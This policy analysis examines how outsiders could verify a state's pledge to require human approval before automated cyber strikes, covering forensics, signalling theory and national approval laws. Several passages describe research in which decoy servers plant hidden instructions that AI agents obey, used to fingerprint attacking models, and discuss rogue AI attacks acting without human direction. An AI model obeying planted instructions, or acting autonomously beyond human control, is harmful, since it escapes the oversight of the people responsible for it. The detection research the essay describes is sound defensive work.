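A is an obvious suspect when the server in C goes down, because the server was attacking A's grid. But the attacker may have had other victims with the same motive, and B might disable the server to destroy evidence. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) defines plausible deniability as the ability to maintain credible doubt about a state's involvement. These other explanations would give A that ability.

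The pledge also gives B a new reason to frame A for an attack. If B struck a clinic in C with tools that looked like A's, it could both damage A's relations with C and make A look like a liar. If A were guilty, it could falsely claim that B had framed it. C should therefore be wary of any single clue that B could have planted, such as code that A is known to have used before.

### What a strike leaves behind

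Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, accepts that inspectors can't reliably detect autonomy before a weapon is used, and proposes forensic checks during and after combat instead. Arms control has traditionally meant monitoring weapons production, which makes sense for nuclear arms because they need special materials and equipment. But a simple autonomous weapon needs little more than basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves.

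Drones leave a good deal of evidence because armies lose so many of them, and the wreckage may contain flight logs, images and video. If a drone seems to have no means of receiving remote commands, Kallenborn regards that as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. The absence of an AI chip would be strong evidence that it did not, but finding one proves little because the chip may only help with guidance. Several hundred drones reacting to events as a group also suggest autonomy, since people are unlikely to be steering each one. Kallenborn doesn't expect certainty from any of this, because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and a swarm may be following a programmed route.

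C's investigators could examine the disabled server in a similar way, starting with its logs and any malware left on it. But A's approval step runs on A's own computers, whereas an autonomous drone carries its decision-making software on board, so the code that reaches C could be identical whether or not an official approved the strike. The number of targets is also a weaker clue here, since one official can review and approve a list of forty servers.

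The recovered code could be strong evidence of a breach in one situation, though, where it spreads by itself, chooses new targets as it goes and cannot receive orders. No official could have reviewed targets that the code selected after its release, so using it would breach the model clause. C could object to such code even without a pledge, because Interface lists the loss of operational control among seven "red flags" for irresponsible cyber operations.

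More recent methods can identify the software behind an attack using only what the victim can see. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that offer an intruding agent something it wants, such as passwords, but first make it do something that helps to identify it. One decoy requires a written entry for an operator's log, and the style of the entry helps to identify the language model. Another leaves a request unanswered to measure how long the agent's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, waits before giving up. In tests, the method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time and the right harness out of four 92 per cent of the time. Writing style still helped to identify agents that had instructions to give a false name.

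Using decoys to identify the model used in an attack would help C link several attacks to the same software, but it has limited value for checking the pledge. It does not show whether an official approved the attack, and B may be able to rent the same model as A. The decoys also have to be in place beforehand, and a tool that disables a server in two seconds won't write a log entry.

How an attacker behaves might reveal more about human involvement. In *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), three experts considered how to distinguish an AI acting on its own from one that a person directs. They most trusted signs of excess, such as work far more thorough than the task needed or great skill used on a trivial target. If A's strike disabled the server and every backup the hosting company had, C might suspect that no official had wanted that, but an official could still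 have approved it, perhaps carelessly. The experts also had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous rogue attack to draw on, and one observed that security teams do not record whether an attack involves AI.

### Speed as evidence

Kallenborn also suggests looking at speed, because autonomous weapons may respond faster than any human could. The same reasoning applies if A disables the server in C within seconds of an attack on A's grid. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much such a clue should count. The figures below are illustrative.

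Start from a 20 per cent chance that A's reply was automated, meaning that no official approved it individually. Suppose that 90 per cent of automated replies come within 30 seconds, but only 2 per cent of individually approved ones do. After a reply within 30 seconds, the chance that it was automated becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.18 / 0.196 ≈ 0.92

A fast reply is a strong clue to automation because approved replies are rarely that fast. But A can easily program its software to wait. If it adds delays so that 95 per cent of automated replies are slow, compared with 98 per cent of approved ones, a slow reply barely changes the chance of automation, which stays at about 20 per cent. The table shows both cases for 1,000 imaginary replies, 200 of them automated.

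| What observers see | Automated replies | Approved replies | Chance that the reply was automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reply, no added delays | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| Slow reply, no added delays | 20 | 784 | 2% |
| Fast reply, delays added | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Slow reply, delays added | 190 | 784 | 20% |

The second row means that an honest A can't prove its good faith by replying slowly, since anyone can add delays. If nobody could, a slow reply would almost clear A of suspicion.

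Delaying would lose A some of the speed that made it want to skip approval. The loss is small if a few minutes are enough to make the response look human. It grows if the attacker keeps moving between servers and A has to pause each time. If A skipped the pauses, a series of strikes that followed the attacker within seconds would be harder to explain than one fast reply.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that response timing is most useful for telling them from people when nobody is trying to disguise it. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up decoy servers containing hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow and an ordinary automated program would not. In their own tests, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds. Over about three months, the decoys recorded more than 8.1 million attempted attacks and only eight possible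 AI agents. In one session, the attacker followed the hidden instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person but could not rule out a slow AI.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) suggests a similar ambiguity in AI agents that browse the web. A long pause may mean that an agent is waiting for confirmation or just reasoning for longer, and timing depends heavily on how developers built the system. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), timing did separate human influence from independent behaviour on a platform where AI agents post, but those agents worked to a regular schedule, so departures from it stood out. A military system need not follow a regular schedule. All three experts in the study by Bollinger and colleagues doubted that timing was reliable, partly because attackers have long randomised it to avoid detection.

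A fast reply might also comply with the pledge. An official could have approved disabling the server after the first wave of an attack, with the software holding the strike until a second wave began an hour later. That would satisfy the model clause, even though the reply came within seconds of the second wave. A might instead have pre-authorised a class of strikes, which the model clause forbids but a looser pledge might allow. Outsiders may also not know how fast the reply was. C sees when its server failed, but only A knows when it detected the attack. B knows when it sent the commands, but would have to admit to the attack to reveal this.

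### Leaks and intelligence

The best evidence about approval is inside A, and outsiders can get it only through spies or insiders. Kallenborn suggests that states may intercept orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons, and that doctrine and training can show whether an accusation is plausible. An intercepted order to switch off the approval step would be better evidence than anything on the server in C. In the illustrative chain above, the chance of showing that a traced strike lacked approval might then rise from 20 to 80 per cent, and the overall chance of exposure from 6 to 24 per cent.

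It is hard to judge how often such evidence would turn up. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat. That is plausible for a fleet of autonomous drones, which an army has to build and test on a large scale. Far fewer people need to know about a changed setting in A's software, although using it routinely for several years would be harder to hide.

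Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn even the normal rules for approving cyber operations. For *Offensive cyber operations*, Skingsley (2023) interviewed experts from nine NATO states and described who authorises such operations as an under-studied question. Some interviewees said the questions had stretched them to their limit. An outsider who doesn't know how a state usually approves a strike will struggle to recognise a departure from that procedure.

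An insider could reveal both the approval procedure and any exceptions to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as widely applicable, and they suit this pledge well, since a listed official would know if A had claimed an approval that official never gave. But the official might face prison for disclosing it, and if only a few people knew about the strike, there would be few suspects for the leak.

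Intelligence is also hard to use in public. If B publishes an intercepted order, A learns which of its communications B can read and changes them. If B keeps the order secret, C has to take B's word for it, even though A suspects B of starting the dispute. C would have more reason to believe a government with no stake in the dispute, especially if the intercept's details matched the logs on C's own server.

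## Public declarations and what makes them costly to break

State A could announce the model clause at the United Nations. It would give up almost nothing by making the speech, and outsiders would probably never find out about an unapproved strike. State B could reasonably suspect that a government planning to let its software strike without human approval would make the same speech.

### What makes a promise informative

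Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it has no downside for the speaker. A promise changes a listener's beliefs only if governments that don't mean it are less likely to make it than governments that do, usually because the insincere ones would lose too much by making it.

During the Cold War, the United States wanted to protect its allies by threatening nuclear war, but carrying out the threat would have been suicidal, so Moscow might not believe it (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). The economist Thomas Schelling argued at the time that a state could tie its own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to go back on its word. For example, the United States could station a few soldiers in West Berlin, whose deaths would force it to fight.

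*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state can make a signal costly. A state sinks costs when it bears them immediately, whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops. It ties its hands when it will bear costs only if it breaks its word, for instance because voters would turn against the leader. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Fearon acknowledges that this logic doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

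Schelling and Fearon focused mainly on threats, but their reasoning also applies to the approval pledge, which is a promise of restraint. Tying hands suits the pledge well because a state that keeps its word expects to lose little.

### The arithmetic of a false pledge

Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to A, in some unit that measures calmer relations with B and C, and that being caught in a breach would cost it 50. The illustrative chain of noticing, tracing and proving above gave outsiders a 6 per cent chance of exposing an unapproved strike. If A makes the pledge and then breaks it once, its expected penalty is:

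0.06 × 50 = 3

A gains 10 and expects to lose 3, so it expects to end up 7 better off than if it had launched the same strike without a pledge. Insincere governments will therefore pledge as readily as sincere ones, and B learns nothing from the announcement. The expected penalty exceeds the gain of 10 only when the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. A false pledge is then worse than none, so a government that calculates correctly will pledge only if it intends to comply.

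| Evidence available to outsiders | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Net gain from a false pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 6% | 3 | 7 |
| Perfect tracing of noticed strikes | 12% | 6 | 4 |
| Break-even point | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Strong inside evidence, such as an intercepted order | 24% | 12 | −2 |
| Perfect evidence about approval | 30% | 15 | −5 |

Repeated cheating raises the chance of exposure. If strikes are independent, as assumed earlier, that chance would pass 20 per cent at the fourth strike. The threshold therefore matters most for a state that wants to reserve automatic strikes for one or two emergencies.

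Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model a state that would like to break a promise and show that it will comply if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. Their model assumes that everyone sees the breach. A's breach might go unseen, so the penalty has to be multiplied by the chance of exposure, which gives 3. A would therefore skip approval only when doing so was worth more than 3. If A's official usually answers within ten minutes, the time saved by skipping approval may not be worth that much. Faster approval would make the pledge easier to believe as well as easier to keep.

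Raising the penalty has limited use because it can also discourage honest states from pledging. At a 6 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed about 167 to deter an insincere state. If other states raised it to 200, an honest state with a 5 per cent chance of being framed or wrongly blamed would expect to lose 10, which is everything it gained by pledging. Heavy penalties work only when observers can tell guilty states from innocent ones reasonably well.

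Upfront costs have a different weakness. If being believed were worth 10 and pledging cost 8 upfront, an honest A would come out 2 ahead, while a cheat that also expected to lose 3 would end up 1 behind. But this works only if both value being believed equally. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state may gain more from reassuring others, because it can exploit their trust later. If being believed were worth 12 to the cheat, it would come out 1 ahead by pledging.

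### Who would punish A?

The penalty of 50 is an assumption, and there is mixed evidence on whether voters would impose one close to that size. In a 2014 experiment reported in *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked 2,226 Americans to judge a president's handling of a foreign invasion. When the president had threatened to send troops and then did so, 53 per cent approved. When the president had promised to stay out and then sent troops, 41 per cent approved, a penalty of 12 percentage points. The penalty for breaking a threat to intervene was larger, at 22 points.

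The penalty for breaking the promise almost disappeared when the president cited new information and said that military experts supported the change. Approval was then 51 per cent, which the experiment could not distinguish from 53 per cent. A's government could nearly always give an excuse of this kind by saying it had just learned of an imminent blackout. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a replication run in 2021, found no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out.

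Neither experiment concerned cyber operations, and the participants knew what the president had done. A's voters might never hear of an unapproved strike, and might not care if it had protected their electricity. Precise wording could help a little. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may take a promise to stay out as applying only "at this time", while a threat usually specifies what will trigger it, so a broken threat is easier to recognise. The model clause is specific enough to avoid some of this vagueness.

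B would also have to know that A's leaders would face a political penalty at home for breaking the pledge. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* offers some evidence that adversaries can recognize such penalties. In a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, people in a threatened country correctly perceived that a rival leader would face a domestic penalty for backing down. That result is about threats rather than pledges, though, and the penalty can only reassure B if A's voters would impose it.

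Foreign governments are more likely to punish A. Patell and Guest cite research in which a reputation for restraint made a state's reassurances more believable, so a breach could make A's later promises on other subjects less believable. C could also retaliate. The next time someone attacks A from rented servers in C, A will want the hosting company to disconnect the customer quickly, and C's officials may be slow to help a government that misled them.

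### Human control of nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for the approval pledge is a series of statements on who decides to use nuclear weapons. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They did not define human control, list the critical actions or offer any way to check compliance, though elsewhere in the paper they call for arms control treaties that are "reciprocal and verifiable". They also describe the promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so making it required no change.

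In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement adds China but covers less than the 2022 text, because it mentions only the decision. Either country could let an AI warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response and still comply, as long as a person gave the order.

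Governments have since repeated the promise without making it more precise. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration said in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Russia reported to the same treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role, and India said in February that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Russia has also opposed using terms like "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The complaint is fair, but the major nuclear powers are not holding talks that could produce a definition.

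States pledging human approval would have to settle which actions the pledge covers and what its terms mean. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states broadly agree on human control but have not said which actions must stay under it. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions and directing forces.

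A loosely worded pledge can allow a great deal of automation, as a Soviet system from the Cold War shows. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop* that Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, used sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no link to the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. Because a person would still make the final decision, such a system could arguably comply with the Biden–Xi statement.

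The nuclear promises may still be sincere. A government has strong reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war, whatever it has told others. A cyber unit risks less from a mistake and gains more from speed, so an equally vague pledge of human approval for cyber responses would deserve less trust.

Promises never to use nuclear weapons first are a harder test, because a state might badly want to break one in a war. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, examined reactions to such pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. Adversaries seemed to believe them only when relations were already fairly good or when the state's military was unable to strike first. Neither condition would hold between A and B, because they are rivals and A could always switch off its approval step. C has no quarrel with A, so it is more likely to believe A's pledge.

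### Promises without checks

Broader pledges on military AI follow the same pattern. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States issued in 2023 for other states to endorse, included human control of nuclear decisions among about a dozen "best practices", according to DefenseScoop. It said that governments "should" maintain such control, so an endorsing state had little it could clearly break. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) groups the declaration with the 2022 nuclear paper and a 2024 summit document, and observes that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still centre on keeping a human in the loop.

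Some governments are much less willing to accept binding rules. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Both countries had reaffirmed human control of nuclear weapons the same year. They may have several reasons for resisting a treaty, but signalling theory would predict that governments prefer promises they can break with little consequence.

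Another UN effort, announced in October 2026, has so far imposed no obligations either. The UN's disarmament research institute has set up a centre on AI and security with money from all five major nuclear powers. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the institute's head was vague about what its new forum on military AI would do, and the guidelines it is preparing for industry are voluntary.

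Arms control agreements often lack any check on compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. Some let an independent body check compliance, some rely on states to report on themselves, and some only provide for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

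These figures count minor and major agreements equally, and they don't show whether states broke the unsupervised agreements more often. They do suggest that B shouldn't treat A's refusal of inspections as proof of bad faith, since governments have often made promises without accepting inspections.

Wan and colleagues find a more hopeful example in the treaty banning cluster munitions. A coalition of states negotiated it outside the usual UN forum, with a deadline and with voting instead of consensus, and 111 states signed. They argue that the treaty damaged the reputations of states that used the weapons, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have openly used them. A group of states could adopt the approval pledge in the same way, so that a breach would offend every member. But a breach would be harder to detect, because skipping approval leaves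 no visible evidence like the unexploded bomblets that cluster munitions leave on the ground.

### Ways to raise the cost

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties could outweigh the gains from overwhelming dominance. A has much less to gain from breaking the approval pledge, perhaps a few minutes saved on a strike, so some of their proposals may suit the pledge better than the problem they were meant to solve. They also worry that a state's intentions can change when new people take office or existing leaders change their minds, and this concern applies fully to the pledge.

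| Proposal | What A might do | How well it suits the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeat the pledge to B and C, especially after a change of government | Helpful, but still cheap talk |
| Choice of personnel | Appoint cautious people to the listed posts | Slightly; outsiders can't easily judge them |
| Model specifications, which set out how an AI should behave | Train agents to refuse foreign targets without approval | A useful backup, but training can fail and outsiders can't see the result |
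| Hardware limits on AI | Use chips that restrict dangerous capabilities | Poorly; a simple script needs no AI chip |
| Public procedures for changing the rules | Give notice before weakening the pledge | Well |
| More oversight of secret programmes and the use of force | Tell more legislators about cyber operations | Well, if the legislators are independent |
| Escrow | Deposit assets abroad and forfeit them after a breach | Poorly until evidence improves |
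| Active shields, weapons with built-in limits on use | Build tools that run only against approved targets | Well as a safeguard, less well as proof |
| Automatic penalties | Accept a penalty unless it answers a complaint | Well, in a mild form |

Public procedures are among the easiest of these options to adopt. State A could promise 90 days' notice before withdrawing or weakening the pledge. A new government could still cheat in secret, but it couldn't openly abandon the pledge during a crisis without also breaking the promise of notice, which everyone could check. A statute could make openly abandoning the pledge even harder.

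Escrow would add a material penalty to the reputational one. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them after a breach. With a 6 per cent chance of exposure, however, A's deposit would have to be worth about 117 on top of the existing penalty of 50. The deposit would also give B another reason to frame A.

Active shields are more practical for cyber tools. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack must detect whether one has happened, and both its owner and the enemy may try to fool it. A geographical limit is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its location. The gateway described earlier is also simple, since it only checks for an official's signed approval. Patell and Guest cite permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon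 without authorisation. These locks restrain individuals but not the military as a whole. The gateway would likewise guard against rogue officers and faulty software, but not against a government determined to cheat.

The proposal for automatic penalties draws on the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran under a 2015 Security Council resolution. A party to the nuclear deal could report a serious failure to comply, and sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A could accept a milder rule. If C presented good evidence that a strike came from A, and A failed to show within 30 days that an official had approved it, other states could treat the pledge as broken.

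C would then not have to prove that nobody gave approval, which is the hardest part of its case. If A could never produce a convincing false approval, the illustrative chance of exposure would rise to 30 per cent, which is enough to discourage a false pledge. But A might forge an approval after the complaint, so the rule depends on records that A can't create afterwards.

### Does ambiguity deter better?

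Some strategists would prefer A to say less. Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers*, describes a US practice of "instrumental ambiguity", staying vague about what would provoke a response and what that response would be. NATO, too, says that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause but does not specify how serious the attack would have to be. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023), in *Truth or Dare*, observe that almost all states use both transparency and ambiguity to deter attacks. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold for a response may stay well below it, so on this view A should let B worry that its software might strike back at once.

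Eisenmann is sceptical about ambiguity in cyberspace because adversaries often take it for hesitation and keep their attacks below the likely threshold for a response. But Eisenmann also argues that Germany's restrictive authorisation process may weaken deterrence by making timely retaliation look unlikely. A slow approval process could weaken A's deterrence in the same way, which is another reason to keep an official on duty.

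The pledge still lets A stay vague about which attacks would lead to a response and how severe that response would be. A gives up only the uncertainty about whether its software might act without human approval.

Schwartz and Horowitz provide some evidence on the value of that uncertainty. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than ambiguous ones. All three studies also found some, though inconsistent, evidence that threats were more credible or effective if an automated system would carry them out. The first result favours plain statements, while the second suggests that A may lose some deterrence by promising to keep a person in charge.

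The loss is probably smaller for cyber responses. Automation can strengthen a nuclear threat by removing the chance that a sane leader would refuse to start a suicidal war. Disabling a rented server is not suicidal, so B has little reason to doubt that A's official would approve it. But compared with ambiguous threats, automated nuclear threats led the British public to see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to support military spending. A would hope to avoid this sort of reaction by making the pledge.

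Reiter doubts that states tie their hands as often as Schelling thought, because leaders want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. The approval pledge preserves that freedom because an official can always refuse to strike back, while software that retaliates automatically removes some of it. A government that values this freedom has a reason to keep the pledge even if nobody could detect a violation.

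## Domestic law and independent overseers

A minister can withdraw an approval pledge made only in a speech by giving another speech. If State A's parliament enacts the model clause as a statute, the government needs a vote to repeal it, and foreign diplomats can read the text. An officer who launched an unapproved strike would also be breaking A's own law.

Such a statute gives B and C several things to check. It identifies the post whose holder must approve and sets a procedure that creates paperwork. It can require the government to report operations to people outside the chain of command. It also increases the number of people who would have to break the law or keep quiet to hide a breach.

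Some invented figures show why the number of people matters. Suppose that each person who knows about an unapproved strike has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of three people does so is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

For twelve people it is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

That is just above the 20 per cent at which, on the earlier figures, a false pledge stopped being worthwhile. But the calculation overstates the law's effect, because a unit that skips approval will also avoid telling the overseers, and colleagues who share a secret tend to keep it as a group. A statute helps most when someone outside the unit would notice a missing record, such as a commission that hears from C about a strike and finds no file on it.

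### Japan's commission

Japan has come close to writing the pledge into law. In 2025 its parliament passed two laws on active cyber defence, which let the police and armed forces enter and disable computers used in attacks. Most of those computers will be abroad. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (2025) reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack-related traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

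The bill that Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published sets out the procedure in Article 6-2 of the law on police duties. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. These officers may act only when the need is urgent because malicious traffic or code could otherwise seriously harm people or property. Unless there is good reason to think the target computer is in Japan, only officers of the national agency may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister. They then submit a request, with the result of that consultation, to an independent commission, which approves it if it meets the statutory conditions.

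Afterwards, the officer must notify whoever runs the computer, unless this would hamper the defence or nobody can find the operator. If A had the same rule, the hosting company in C would normally receive a notice from A. If a server failed and no notice came, C would have a reason to ask questions, although A could cite the exceptions in reply.

In an emergency, an officer can act without the commission's prior approval. This exception applies if the computer is already sending traffic that seriously disrupts critical systems or threatens to, or if there is another special reason there is no time to ask. The officer must then promptly inform the commission, which checks whether the action was proper and can recommend changes to the police. The attack on A's power grid would fit this exception. So Japanese law does not require independent prior approval in the situation where automation is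 most tempting. It still gives the decision to a designated officer under the command of the agency's head, and the duty to consult the foreign minister has no emergency exception.

The armed forces follow the same steps after an order from the prime minister. The order must specify the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and how long they may last. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* reports that the authority also covers responses to attacks on US military systems in Japan.

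Ministers can also prepare a response in advance. Under its 2025 guideline on access and neutralisation measures, Japan's National Security Council deliberates on a response policy before any action against computers abroad. Each policy typically covers a whole campaign by one attacker. Ministries then settle the details so that the police or armed forces can move quickly. This resembles pre-authorisation, but the guideline keeps the statutory steps, including the request to the commission. Article 6-2 does not mention automation or specify whether one approval may cover a whole class of computers. An agency that wants its software to act under a standing approval would have to persuade the commission or rely on the emergency exception.

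The commission must report to parliament each year and publish a summary. It is too early to judge its record, because the powers were expected to take up to a year and a half to become operational, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law*. The legislative process was at least public. Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* quotes a Kyodo News report that the government revised the legislation after opposition parties raised concerns about overreach.

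### The United States tells Congress afterwards

Under American law, a more senior official makes the decision and the outside check comes later. Chesney's *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* describes the rules as of summer 2020. Covert action, which normally means secret operations abroad that the government does not intend to acknowledge, requires a written "finding" by the president. Presidents have a reason to reject bad ideas because they cannot later deny knowing about an operation after signing a finding for it.

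In 2018 Congress exempted secret military cyber operations from the rules for covert action, because arguments about what counted as covert action were delaying them. The president or the defence secretary must still authorise each operation, but need not do so in writing. Another 2018 provision authorises Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to act in foreign networks against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and defence secretary, or people deputised to act for them, must first determine that such a campaign exists.

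Between 2013 and 2019, Congress also imposed several duties to report:

- The defence secretary must notify the two Armed Services Committees in writing within 48 hours of a cyber operation meant to have effects abroad, except where US forces are already involved in hostilities.
- If the president delegates cyber authority to the secretary, the committees must hear within 15 days. The same deadline applies to any "concept of operations" the secretary approves under that authority, and the notice must cover its objectives, the countries involved and any related orders.
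- The committees also receive quarterly briefings on offensive and other significant operations.

None of this clearly prevents software from acting under a standing approval. One provision of the 2018 law covers operations carried out as part of a military plan that the president or secretary has approved, so a plan signed in January could arguably cover a strike in December. A notice could alert legislators to such a plan, but the 48-hour rule does not require proof that anyone reviewed the particular server targeted. Chesney thought judging how well the notices work would require extensive interviews with the people who handle them.

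### Switzerland and Britain

Switzerland's rule is shorter and stricter. Under Article 37 of its Intelligence Service Act, in force since 2017, the intelligence service may enter computers abroad that are being used to attack Swiss critical infrastructure, and may do so to disrupt, prevent or slow access to information. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member cabinet, decides whether to take this step. The article contains no emergency exception, but it doesn't specify how many servers one decision can cover. Getting a decision from seven ministers is also slow if an attacker keeps moving between computers.

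Section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state authorise acts abroad that could otherwise make intelligence officers liable under British law. An authorisation can cover a described class of acts and lasts up to six months before renewal, so a minister could in principle approve a type of cyber response and leave software to carry it out. Under a 2016 law, many warrants to hack computers for information also need a judge's approval, but section 7 authorisations do not. The government does publish some of its thinking. Herpig cites a primer by the National Cyber Force, which conducts British cyber operations. An outgoing intelligence chief called the primer a benchmark for the country's approach.

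| System | Who approves | Main exception | What outsiders can read | Could software act under a standing approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The commission, after the police consult the foreign minister | No time to ask the commission, which reviews the action later | Law, guideline, annual summary | Unclear |
| US armed forces | President or defence secretary | The president may delegate authority, with notice to Congress | Statutes, but not the notices | Probably, under an approved plan |
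| US programme for private companies | Two officials, in writing | None for urgency | Memorandum, but not its annex | Possibly, within one approved package |
| Switzerland | Federal Council | None in Article 37 | Law, overseer's annual reports | Unclear |
| Britain (section 7) | Secretary of state | A senior official may sign in urgent cases if the minister has agreed | Law, primer, overseer's annual reports | Probably, for a described class |

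Every system in the table involves a person at some point in the process, but none expressly forbids software from choosing and striking a target under an earlier approval. State A could enact that ban in one sentence, and foreign lawyers would notice if it refused.

### What Washington changed in 2026

The US government issued two relevant memoranda in 2026 that push policy in different directions. The first, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop, so a tool that disables a server in two seconds could meet the definition as long as someone can watch it and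 correct it afterwards. The public text does not require prior approval for anything an AI system does, and a classified annex was due within 90 days.

The June memorandum also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update is a chance to tighten definitions, because the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

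Members of Congress were worried. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision limited human judgement or shortened testing. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Another provision, listed by the policy database AGORA, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive.

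These efforts may do little for the approval pledge. The 2023 directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, and disabling a rented server is rarely lethal. Unless the update widens the directive's scope, even a much stricter text would not cover external cyber responses. The annual review also means that foreign governments can't count on any particular wording for more than a year.

The August memorandum, on private companies acting against foreign criminal groups, does add a human approval step, the written sign-off by two officials described earlier. The White House also barred those officials from approving anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that exceeds the approved limits must stop and report it. The memorandum's examples of this all involve Americans or computers in the United States, but the wording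 is broad enough to cover a clinic in C.

The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million and to forfeit it if the company breaks its contract. This is a small domestic version of the escrow discussed above. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's briefing, emphasises that companies still can't "hack back" on their own initiative.

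The officials who run the programme must report on it every year to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to inform Congress or the public. The memorandum also encourages automation to "streamline" the programme, which might include drafting the packages that the officials sign. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticises the memorandum for lacking key details. Just Security has proposed that the government notify several congressional committees when it certifies an AI system for the programme, and that operators keep tamper-proof logs.

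### Secret overseers and absent courts

Even if A copied the best parts of these laws, B could still object that it can't see the overseers at work. A commission that approves strikes has to meet in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it reviews requests carefully or approves them automatically. Its members also live in A and want its power supply protected, so they may be much stricter about spying on A's citizens than about a strike on a server in C.

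Courts are unlikely to enforce approval rules for operations against computers abroad. Both 2026 memoranda expressly create no rights enforceable against the US government, so a hosting company in C could not sue for a breach of their approval rules. Judges do get involved when the computers are in the United States. For example, Herpig lists the May 2023 disruption of Russia's Snake malware, which the Justice Department announced as court-authorised. The warrant covered infected computers in the United States.

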